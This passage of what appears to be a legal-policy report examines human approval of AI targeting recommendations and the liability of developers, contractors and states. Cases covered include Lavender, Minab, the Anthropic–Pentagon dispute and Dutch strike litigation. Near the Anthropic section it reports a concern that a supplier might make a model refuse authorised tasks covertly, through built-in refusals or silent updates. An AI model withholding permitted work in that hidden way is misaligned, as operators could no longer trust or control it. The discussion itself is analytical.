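The most serious allegations about token approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as an AI system that rated how likely a person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

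According to these sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons or the raw data behind each name. One source spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing and described the role as a "stamp of approval". Officers often checked only whether the target was a man, since the armed groups did not recruit women as fighters. Sources also said that superiors pressed for more targets.

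The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database does not list people eligible for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

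Nobody outside the army has been able to check the two accounts against a complete set of approval records. The six sources are anonymous, and their experience may not represent every unit. But they described the procedure in detail from the inside, while the army's reply deals mostly with what the rules require. Both accounts could be partly right, since the army could require independent examination and a unit could ignore that rule under pressure. Whether Lavender is "an AI system" or "a database" matters less, because it worked as a decision-support system if officers treated its output as sufficient reason to attack.

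A 20-second check could not have done what the army said its analysts had to do. If the reported 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. The number of people attacked by mistake could differ, because the rate may not be accurate and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Still, an officer who knew the rate had reason to check each name carefully and no basis for assuming it was right.

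### An illustration: a thousand recommendations a day

The numbers in this example are invented. A system recommends 1,000 targets a day, and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. Each reviewer works ten hours a day, or 600 minutes. The catch rate is the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject, and it rises with the time available.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target | Assumed catch rate | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
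|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 18 | 80% | 40 | 10 |

A human approves every target in all three cases, so a government could truthfully promise human approval in each. But the two-person team approves four times as many wrong targets as the team of thirty. Even the largest team approves ten wrong targets a day, or 300 a month.

If a second group of ten checks everything the first group approves, and the two checks are independent and equally good, the 20 remaining errors fall to 8. But the second group may catch almost nothing if it looks at the same outdated picture and sees that a colleague has already given approval. Skitka and colleagues found in another experiment that pairs of people were as likely as individuals to follow a computer's mistaken instructions, so requiring a second approval may do little.

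Reviewers can do better by spending more time where errors are likely. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong targets are among 200 with old images. The ten reviewers spend half their time on those 200, or 15 minutes per target, and the other half on the remaining 800, or just under four minutes per target. If they catch 85 per cent of the errors in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, about 12 remain instead of 20. The army can do this without hiring anyone or buying a new model, as long as it knows where its errors come from.

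A better model makes errors rarer, and people often miss what they rarely see. If only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, reviewers see ten errors a day among 990 correct targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If the catch rate in the example fell from 60 to 30 per cent, seven errors would remain, still far fewer than the earlier 20, so the better model is worth having. But the reviewers would stop only three errors a day, and the safety of the process would depend almost entirely on the software.

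### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it, by taking the moral and legal blame when the system fails.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Public accounts nevertheless emphasised operator error. Elish also discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over.

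In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the vehicle's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was the job, but Uber had given a bored person the task of catching rare errors, which people do badly.

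The theory fits military cases less well. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the defence secretary had the only letter of censure withdrawn. Nobody faced punishment for the Kabul drone strike. Armed forces often protect their operators because they need people willing to make dangerous decisions. More commonly in military cases, an inquiry attributes the deaths to human error and nobody suffers much for it, but the system is still protected because the arrangement that made the error likely receives little attention.

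People can also use Elish's argument to excuse too much. A person is a crumple zone when an organisation holds them responsible for an outcome they lacked the time, information or power to change. An analyst who has twenty minutes, a clear picture and the authority to refuse doesn't fit that description. Blaming that analyst for approving the identification of a school as a barracks would be fair, whatever mistakes the designers made. A rule that requires only formal approval can create crumple zones, because it guarantees that someone's name is on the file even if that person could not have changed the outcome.

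### What approval should prove

A signature proves that an official authorised the strike, which is usually enough to attribute the decision to the state, but it does not prove that anyone complied with the duty to verify the target. A government that presents human approval as one of its precautions should have to show what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and what would have happened if the reviewer had said no. At Minab, the existence of a final human review would help the United States only if that review could realistically have exposed the old entry.

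If approval was only a formality, it should count against the state. The state chose how many people reviewed the advice, how fast they had to work and what their screens showed. It may have known from its own tests that reviewers with only a few seconds catch almost no errors. A tribunal could then treat the approval as evidence that the state failed to take a feasible precaution, even if every reviewer followed instructions.

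An individual's approval shows that they took part in the strike, but not that they acted knowingly or recklessly. A reviewer who received only an address and a confidence score knew very little about the building. But a reviewer who knew the review was a sham and kept signing is in much the same position as the analyst who passes on a doubtful target to clear a backlog.

The rate of refusals offers some evidence of how carefully reviewers check recommendations, but a reviewer who approves 998 out of 1,000 may be careless or may have an excellent system. Armed forces could find out by adding test targets that they know to be wrong and measuring how many the reviewers catch, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into luggage scans. The system would have to remove every test target automatically before it reached a weapon. An army that never measured this would have trouble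 arguing that approval was a serious safeguard, particularly for a long, planned campaign.

Requiring informed approval of every shot would be impractical when a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. As with other air-defence systems in automatic mode, any review should examine the earlier decision to activate the system and set its limits. That would be more honest than having a sailor press a button and treating the press as a considered decision.

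Approval can also identify who must explain the decision first. Ramos immediately told his commander that the order to fire had been his decision and his responsibility, before anyone knew whether he had been careless. An army needs officers who will take responsibility like this, and it should be able to ask them what they saw and why they approved. It should then question the people who designed the screen, set the quota and chose the number of reviewers.

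## The liability of developers and contractors

The people who trained the model and designed the screen often work for private companies and are not subject to military discipline. If a decision-support system contributed to the strike on the warehouse, the flour merchant's family might try to sue its developer. They would first have to find out which software the commander used, but the contract and the target file are probably secret. They would also need a court with jurisdiction over the company, and evidence that the product was defective or the developer careless. The company would reply that an officer made the decision. In the United States, a court may dismiss the case under federal law before anyone examines the software.

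### The government contractor defence

Suits against American suppliers usually rest on state tort law, the ordinary law of accidents and defective products. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court established when federal law overrides state tort law. Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The manufacturer could not satisfy both the contract and the duty that the father claimed under state law. Congress had also kept the government immune from suits over discretionary choices such as helicopter design, and a judgment against the manufacturer would have penalised that choice indirectly.

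The defence requires that the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

A general-purpose AI model will usually fail the first test. The developer trains it before any ministry orders it, and the contract specifies what the model should do, such as summarise intelligence reports, but not how it should weigh one report against another. The justices said in 1988 that federal law would generally not protect the supplier of a stock product. They gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, so the manufacturer can fulfil the contract and still add any safety feature state law requires. An off-the-shelf language model is much more like that air conditioner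 than the helicopter hatch.

The defence is more likely to cover custom features. Suppose a company offers a warning that appears whenever a target's picture is more than five years old, and officers reject it in writing because it slows them down. A suit over the missing warning would in effect challenge the officers' decision, so the defence would probably succeed. The defence could therefore protect the maker of a product like Maven, which combines commercial models with functions built for the military, against claims over some defects but not others.

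The second element is hard to apply to software that learns. If the specification demands 95 per cent accuracy and the model achieves it, the company can say that a wrong label falls within the 5 per cent the government accepted. A claimant would answer that the government accepted a rate of error, not a particular flaw that the company could have removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have also disagreed about whether the defence covers manufacturing defects as well as design defects. Corrupted files that enter the training data contrary to the developer's plan look more like a manufacturing defect than a design defect.

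Under the third element, a company that knows from internal tests that its model confuses clinics with command posts must tell the buyer. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would hardly be enough. The rule covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that tested little would have little to disclose, which makes the first element more important as a limit on the defence.

### Combat and the makers of the Aegis system

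Relatives of some of those who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for the negligence of the USS *Vincennes*'s crew and several companies for defects in the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims. Judge Stephen Reinhardt held that courts could decide such a case, but that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, excludes claims arising from combatant activities "during time of war". He held that this exception didn't require a declaration of war, and that a significant series of hostile encounters that the executive had deliberately entered was enough. The 2026 campaign against Iran would easily meet that test.

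Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious in battle, it made little sense to compensate a few of war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to protect their own lives. The exception would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

Private companies do not share the government's immunity, but the court extended the exception to them using the reasoning in *Boyle*. Reinhardt wrote that in wartime encounters "no duty of reasonable care" exists towards the people against whom authorised force is directed. Holding the manufacturers liable would have created through them a duty that Congress had chosen not to impose on the navy. A year later, in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, Letts (1993) dismissed a suit against a missile manufacturer over the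 accidental deaths of American Marines in the Gulf War.

The first reason is persuasive when applied to a sailor with four minutes to identify an aircraft, but not to an engineer who designed the display years earlier in peacetime. An engineer who expects lawsuits may test a product more thoroughly, which harms nobody in combat. The ruling also treats airline passengers as associated with the enemy. Taken at face value, it would defeat a claim by the warehouse family, however careless the developer had been, because American forces aimed at the building.

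### Contractors who depart from their instructions

The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) has made this kind of protection less certain. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of the logistics company Fluor at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016 he built a bomb with tools he did not need for his job and walked around the base unescorted for nearly an hour. Nayeb detonated the bomb when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. The army concluded that Fluor's lax supervision was the main contributing factor.

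Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command, even though Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed the very conduct the claimant complains of. An older rule, from a case about dikes on the Missouri River, likewise covers contractors who did exactly what the government validly asked of them. The Court sent the case back without finding Fluor liable, so Hencely still has to prove negligence.

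For software, much now depends on what the military asked for. If the contract required a warning about old pictures and the developer removed it in an update without telling anyone, a victim could argue that the company had departed from its instructions, as Fluor allegedly did. If the military had ordered the removal, the company would have a strong defence. The hardest case is a contract that said nothing about old pictures. The air-conditioner example suggests that state law would apply, but a court following *Koohi* could still hold that the company owed no duty to people in a building that American forces meant to hit. Hencely was an American soldier, not someone whom American forces had attacked, so his case does not settle the question.

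Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that Fluor would blame the army for admitting a former Taliban member. He warned that lawyers might question commanders and demand secret documents, and that a jury might then judge wartime policy. These problems would be worse in a targeting case, because the company's main defence would be that an officer approved the strike. They are a reason for strict secrecy orders, and perhaps for Congress to create a separate compensation scheme, but a weak reason to protect a company that concealed a defect from the army. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider how they assess risk and price their contracts.

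### The Abu Ghraib verdict and its reversal

Foreign victims also used to rely on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners for torts that violate international law. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, three Iraqis whom American forces had held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, a company that supplied interrogators. According to Fortune (2024), they argued that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees. They did not allege that the interrogators had inflicted the abuse themselves. After 16 years of litigation, a jury in November 2024 awarded each plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict 2-1 in March 2026, according to Just Security.

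The verdict lasted only until the summer. On 23 June, the Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) that judges may not create new claims under the 1789 statute for violations of international law. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco, a technology company, had built surveillance systems that China used to identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. The Court also held that a separate statute on torture does not cover people who merely aid torture. The decision left open, at most, claims like those an eighteenth-century lawyer would have recognised for piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct.

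The Iraqi plaintiffs argued that torture for profit in a place beyond any sovereign's law resembled piracy, and the appeals court had once called CACI a modern-day pirate. But on 28 August the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so it does not by itself prevent another suit on a different legal basis. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) describes the case as the only suit by victims of American torture after the September 11 attacks to have reached a trial.

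*Cisco* matters for AI suppliers because selling a tool that helps a government find people is the kind of conduct the plaintiffs complained of. Foreign victims can still try suing under ordinary tort law, and *Hencely* has weakened one defence against such suits. The Iraqis had also brought ordinary tort claims, but after years of appeals only two claims under the 1789 statute remained.

### Product liability in the European Union

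The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more generous to victims. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company owes the victim the same amount even if a third party, such as a careless officer, contributed to the harm.

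Unlike the AI Act, the directive contains no general exclusion for military products. If targeting software from a German company mislabeled a farmhouse near a training range in Poland, an officer relied on the label, and a shell injured the farmer, the farmer would have a plausible claim against the company. The parties would still argue about what safety a bystander may expect from software meant to help people use force, although misidentifying a farmhouse does not serve that purpose.

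The directive is likely to matter only rarely for a strike outside Europe. Under the EU's rules on which country's law applies, a court would normally use the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there, and otherwise often the law of the place where the injury occurred. If someone died in Iran, a European court would therefore probably apply Iranian law to the family's claim instead of the directive. Military secrecy could also make disclosure much harder than in a case about a faulty car. The directive is more likely to matter for accidents at home and for software that soldiers share with civilians.

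### When company staff become accomplices

Criminal law applies to executives and engineers as well as soldiers. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies. Under the Rome Statute's ordinary rule on aiding a crime, an accomplice must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A salesperson who wants only the commission may not meet that test, even if they know what the customer is doing. A separate provision covers people who contribute to a group's crime knowing that the group intends to commit it. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal generally required only that accomplices knew their acts assisted the crime and that their help had a substantial effect on it.

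Some national courts have convicted suppliers on the basis of what they knew. Dutch judges convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent. Some countries, including France, can also prosecute the company itself. In 2021, France's highest criminal court ruled in a case about the cement maker Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity, even if it does not share the perpetrators' aims, when it knows that they are committing or will commit such crimes and its help makes the crimes easier to commit.

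Knowing that 2 per cent of a model's labels are wrong does not by itself make a developer an accomplice to a war crime. Someone else must have committed a crime, and an officer who honestly trusted a wrong label generally has not. But if a company's support engineer saw from the records that analysts were knowingly approving strikes on schools, and kept tuning the system to help them approve more targets, a court that required only knowledge could convict the engineer. At the International Criminal Court, where aiding a crime requires the purpose of facilitating it, the defence would probably argue that the engineer's purpose was to keep a customer.

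### What a contract can settle

A contract cannot reduce what the state owes its victims, but it can determine what a supplier must disclose and who finally pays. It can also limit where the customer may use a system and for what purposes. A clause that forbids use in towns until someone has tested the model there also serves as a warning. If a ministry ignores the clause, the company can suspend the service or sue for breach, and officials can no longer claim they did not know about the weakness.

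A warranty is a promise about the product. In a hypothetical contract, the developer guarantees that the model will wrongly flag no more than 2 per cent of civilian buildings in an agreed set of test images. An update raises the figure to 6 per cent. In a district with 4,000 civilian buildings, the expected number of false alarms would rise from 80 to 240. If one of them leads to a strike and the ministry compensates the affected family, the ministry would have a good basis for recovering money from the developer. A guarantee that the model will never make a mistake would be useless, because no sensible developer could give it.

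An indemnity shifts the cost of liability from one party to another. CACI asked the United States to reimburse it for any judgment against it, but the Fourth Circuit dismissed the request as moot once there was no judgment left to pay. American agencies can also agree to cover their contractors for some unusually hazardous risks. A company may refuse to supply a dangerous product without that protection, but a company that never bears a loss has less reason to prevent one. An indemnity could reasonably exclude defects that the supplier knew about and hid.

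None of these clauses works well without records. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that the state keep logs of the model's version, its instructions, the applicable rules and what people did with the output. It also proposes that the state be able to keep or restore an older version when a supplier changes the model. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data on proprietary systems to check them properly. If it cannot, it may be unable to enforce a warranty or to explain to a tribunal why a strike went wrong. The parties can agree on a right to inspect the logs after an incident much more easily when they first sign the contract than once they are blaming each other.

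### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage limits reached two federal courts. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

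The government went far beyond ending the contract. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

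The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

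The two courts also reached opposite final rulings. In late August, Lin held that the designation before her was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and called the government's evidence "slim". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

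On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. That prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, a suggestive but small sample.

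The Pentagon disputed two important limits that Anthropic set on the use of Claude. Neither would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in a decision-support system, the kind of use that contributes to a mistake like the one in the warehouse. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began, the day after Hegseth's deadline.

### Who should set the limits

A supplier knows things about its product that the buyer does not. If its engineers think a model is too unreliable to choose targets on its own, refusing to sell it for that purpose is ordinary product safety. Companies are also free to decline work they consider wrong, and their staff can face prosecution if they knowingly help a customer commit crimes. A promise to permit only lawful uses gives limited protection where the law is vague or disputed, as it often is for military AI.

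People who want elected governments to set the limits on military AI point out that voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. They argue that the state should decide which lawful tools its forces may use, because it bears the legal responsibility for an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of software that operations depend on. Wei and Shu write that a supplier could exercise such control without bad intentions by building refusals into the model, changing its behaviour in an update, or withdrawing access, and that the user may be unable to find out why an answer is missing.

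Both arguments are more convincing about some limits than others. A company can credibly say that its model cannot reliably tell a clinic from a barracks, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. If a company states its limits before signing, the government can buy elsewhere, whereas a hidden restriction that takes effect during an operation could endanger soldiers and civilians. The government has good reason to insist on control over updates and plenty of notice before a company withdraws. It does not need to punish a company for openly refusing a contract term, and doing so may discourage other suppliers from disclosing weaknesses that commanders need to know about.

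A company's limits also cover only its own product. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon engaged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025 and has since certified xAI's Grok for classified systems. If one supplier forbids a use, the military may turn to another that allows it. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and voters could hold accountable the legislators who wrote it.

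## Investigation, proof and compensation

A software company can tell the flour merchant's family that an officer decided to strike, but the officer's state cannot use that answer, because the officer's decision is the state's own conduct. The family still needs someone to establish the facts, a court with power over the state, and a rule that entitles them to compensation. Many claims fail because one of these is missing, before a judge considers whether the strike was lawful.

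### Who investigates

The force that carried out an attack usually investigates it first because it holds the evidence. In March 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that the force behind the Minab attack was responsible for investigating it promptly and impartially, and he called for the findings to be made public (OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*). A force that investigates itself has a reason to be lenient, and it also controls when the findings are released. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon planned to hold back its Minab report until after the November elections.

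A parliament can question ministers and demand papers. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The strike killed many civilians. Germany's top general and its former defence minister lost their posts over how the ministry had handled information about it, and the Bundestag's defence committee then held an inquiry.

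A UN mission is independent of the attacker, but it cannot enter a headquarters or order anyone to hand over a log. A court can often order the log handed over and can make a binding finding, but it acts only when somebody sues. By then the software may have changed and the officers may have retired.

### What an Army Regulation 15-6 inquiry can decide

American forces often examine serious incidents, including Minab, under Army Regulation 15-6, *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (Department of the Army, 2016). A commander appoints an investigating officer, who should outrank anyone whose conduct is in question, and states the inquiry's purpose in writing. The officer may consider anything a reasonable person would think relevant, and a finding needs only more evidence for it than against it.

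Such an inquiry can find that an analyst skipped a check, that a database entry was wrong, or that too few people were reviewing targets. The officer should also examine policies, training and leadership where they are relevant. The army can use the evidence to discipline a soldier, who normally gets at least ten days to reply. But the inquiry cannot convict anyone or award compensation. The officer may give an opinion on the law of war, as the investigators of the 2015 hospital strike did, but no court has to follow it. The commander who receives the report may reject or change its findings, as long as the result fits the evidence.

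Some of these limits matter especially when software is involved. Investigating officers generally cannot subpoena witnesses, and they cannot compel a contractor's employees to testify. An engineer who set the filters on a targeting program could decline to explain them unless the company's contract required its staff to cooperate. Commanders can order only their own personnel to appear, so an inquiry that involves several agencies depends on each agency's voluntary cooperation.

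The regulation also bars officials from appointing an inquiry if they have a conflict of interest, which may arise when the inquiry will examine their own policies. A colonel with a conflict can pass the matter to a general, but the rule works badly if a defence secretary's staffing cuts are among the possible causes, because every commander who could appoint the investigator answers to that secretary.

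The army must keep ordinary reports for at least five years and high-profile ones for at least ten, and a copy of each high-profile report goes to the National Archives. Even ten years may be too short, because Dutch judges ruled on a 2007 bombing in Afghanistan fifteen years after it happened.

### The records that would reconstruct a decision

An investigator who wanted to know why an officer approved the strike on the warehouse would need at least:

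- the version of the model, and the filters and confidence threshold in force that day
- the input data, with the date on which someone took each picture as well as the date on which someone saved it
- the output as the officer saw it, including any warnings and alternatives
- the times at which the officer opened the file, looked at each item and approved the target
- the officer's reasons, written before the strike.

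Without the version number, engineers might test an updated model, see it label the warehouse correctly, and conclude that the software had worked. The log also has to preserve the actual output, even if the model itself is kept, because many language models can give different answers to the same question.

Approval times help distinguish a twelve-second approval from a twelve-minute one, but they cannot show whether the officer spent that time reading. Reasons written beforehand are better evidence than memory, given that pilots in a simulator remembered warning signs that had never appeared. But officers who must type a reason for each of 400 targets a day will soon paste in the same sentence. Investigators would probably learn more if officers wrote a short reason only for targets with old images or conflicting evidence.

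### Secrecy and inference

The state holds nearly all these records, and it may have good reasons to keep them secret. Releasing a target file can expose an informant or show an enemy how to fool a sensor. Some of the data may belong to an ally, and the company may regard the model's workings as a trade secret. If a claimant had to prove every step, a state could defeat almost any claim by withholding its files.

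The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines or produce a document showing that Albania knew of them. The court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved knowledge nor shifted the burden of proof. But because a victim state often cannot obtain direct proof from another state's territory, it may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The judges relied on Albania's close watch over the strait and on experts who thought its lookouts must have seen the minelaying. They required that the inference leave no room for reasonable doubt.

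A claimant could make the same argument about a government's computers, which are even harder to inspect than its coast. If a state logs every recommendation and only the file for the warehouse is missing, a court might infer that the file was damaging. If the state never kept logs, the better inference is that the state cannot show it took the precautions it claims.

Judges do not always draw such inferences. In *Corfu Channel* itself, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the court did not insist on the full text. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission did draw such an inference over the Mekele bombing. An inference against a state should not count against an individual defendant, since an officer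 on trial has no control over what the ministry hides.

### When the state cannot explain its own strike

Two Dutch cases show how proof works in a state's own courts. Both concern conventional bombing, but the claimants faced the same difficulty as victims of an AI system would.

Early on 17 June 2007, Dutch-led forces bombed a walled family compound in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. Airwars (2024), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 11 civilians killed, while Corder, in *Dutch ministry won't appeal unlawful Afghan airstrike ruling*, gives about 20. The government said that Taliban fighters had been using the buildings. The district court in The Hague (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022) rejected the argument that the claim was too old and found that the state had not justified the attack. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* explains that the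 court held that the Netherlands had violated the principle of distinction and so committed a tort.

According to Airwars, the defence ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, and the victims' lawyers replied that it had probably never existed. Either way, the ministry had nothing further to support its case, so it decided not to appeal and agreed to pay damages.

Smit (2024), writing in a Dutch military journal, objects that such lawsuits isolate one action and neglect the rest of the operation. This objection is fair for a battle that had lasted for days, when nobody had time to write careful notes. It is weaker for a decision-support system, which can record what it displayed without taking any of the officer's time.

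The Hawija case is harder because an ally holds the evidence. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch news agency ANP reports at least 70 deaths, and other counts put the toll at 85 or more. In October 2023, eleven victims, including the city's mayor, asked the court in The Hague to hold the Dutch state liable, according to DutchNews' *Hawija victims say Dutch are liable for civilian deaths* (2023).

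Their lawyers argued that the military could have foreseen a large secondary explosion, and that displaced people were living nearby. The government answered that its estimate had predicted only damage to a neighbouring building. It said it could not produce the target file or the estimates for similar strikes because most of this was classified American information. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that supports the victims, the judges held in an interim ruling that a state which claims to have acted lawfully must support the claim, and asked a separate panel to decide whether the government could withhold the evidence. The case was still pending in June 2026.

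A state that relies on an ally's targeting software risks the same position, because it may be unable to defend its own strike if the ally controls the logs. It could avoid this by refusing to strike unless the ally agrees in advance to release the logs to a court, in a closed session if necessary.

The government's own archive was also unreliable. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, an independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, published its report in January 2025. Two months later a newspaper reported that a video of the damage, filmed the morning after the attack, had been destroyed. The ministry then searched again and found it. In a June 2026 debate, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, one member of parliament said that a second commission had ruled out a deliberate cover-up, but that a ministry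 being unable to find its own evidence might be worse than a cover-up.

### Claims between states: Flight PS752

If the victims' government takes up their case, it can sue the other state only if that state has consented. States can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) through a special agreement, a general declaration, or a treaty clause that sends disputes to the court. The Geneva Conventions have no such clause. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and its 1955 friendship treaty with Iran, which had such a clause, ended in 2019. Iran would therefore need another treaty with such a clause, or American agreement, to bring Minab before the court.

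Flight PS752 shows how slow the process can be even when the defendant admits the basic facts. Iranian forces shot down the Ukrainian airliner after takeoff from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Three days later Iran said its military had fired by mistake (The Sun Malaysia's *Canada, others to seek damages from Iran at UN court*). Iran's civil aviation authority later said that a missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the aircraft's apparent direction was off by 107 degrees. The crew had also fired without permission from its headquarters. Iran's application to the ICJ (2025) still describes an error during a heightened military alert.

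Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain first used the Montreal Convention, which Iran had invoked against the United States over Flight 655. A state must request arbitration before it can go to the court. The four states requested it in December 2022 and, after six months without agreement on how to organise it, sued on 4 July 2023 (ICJ's *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023)). According to PS752 Justice, a website that follows the case, Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction, which suspended the main proceedings.

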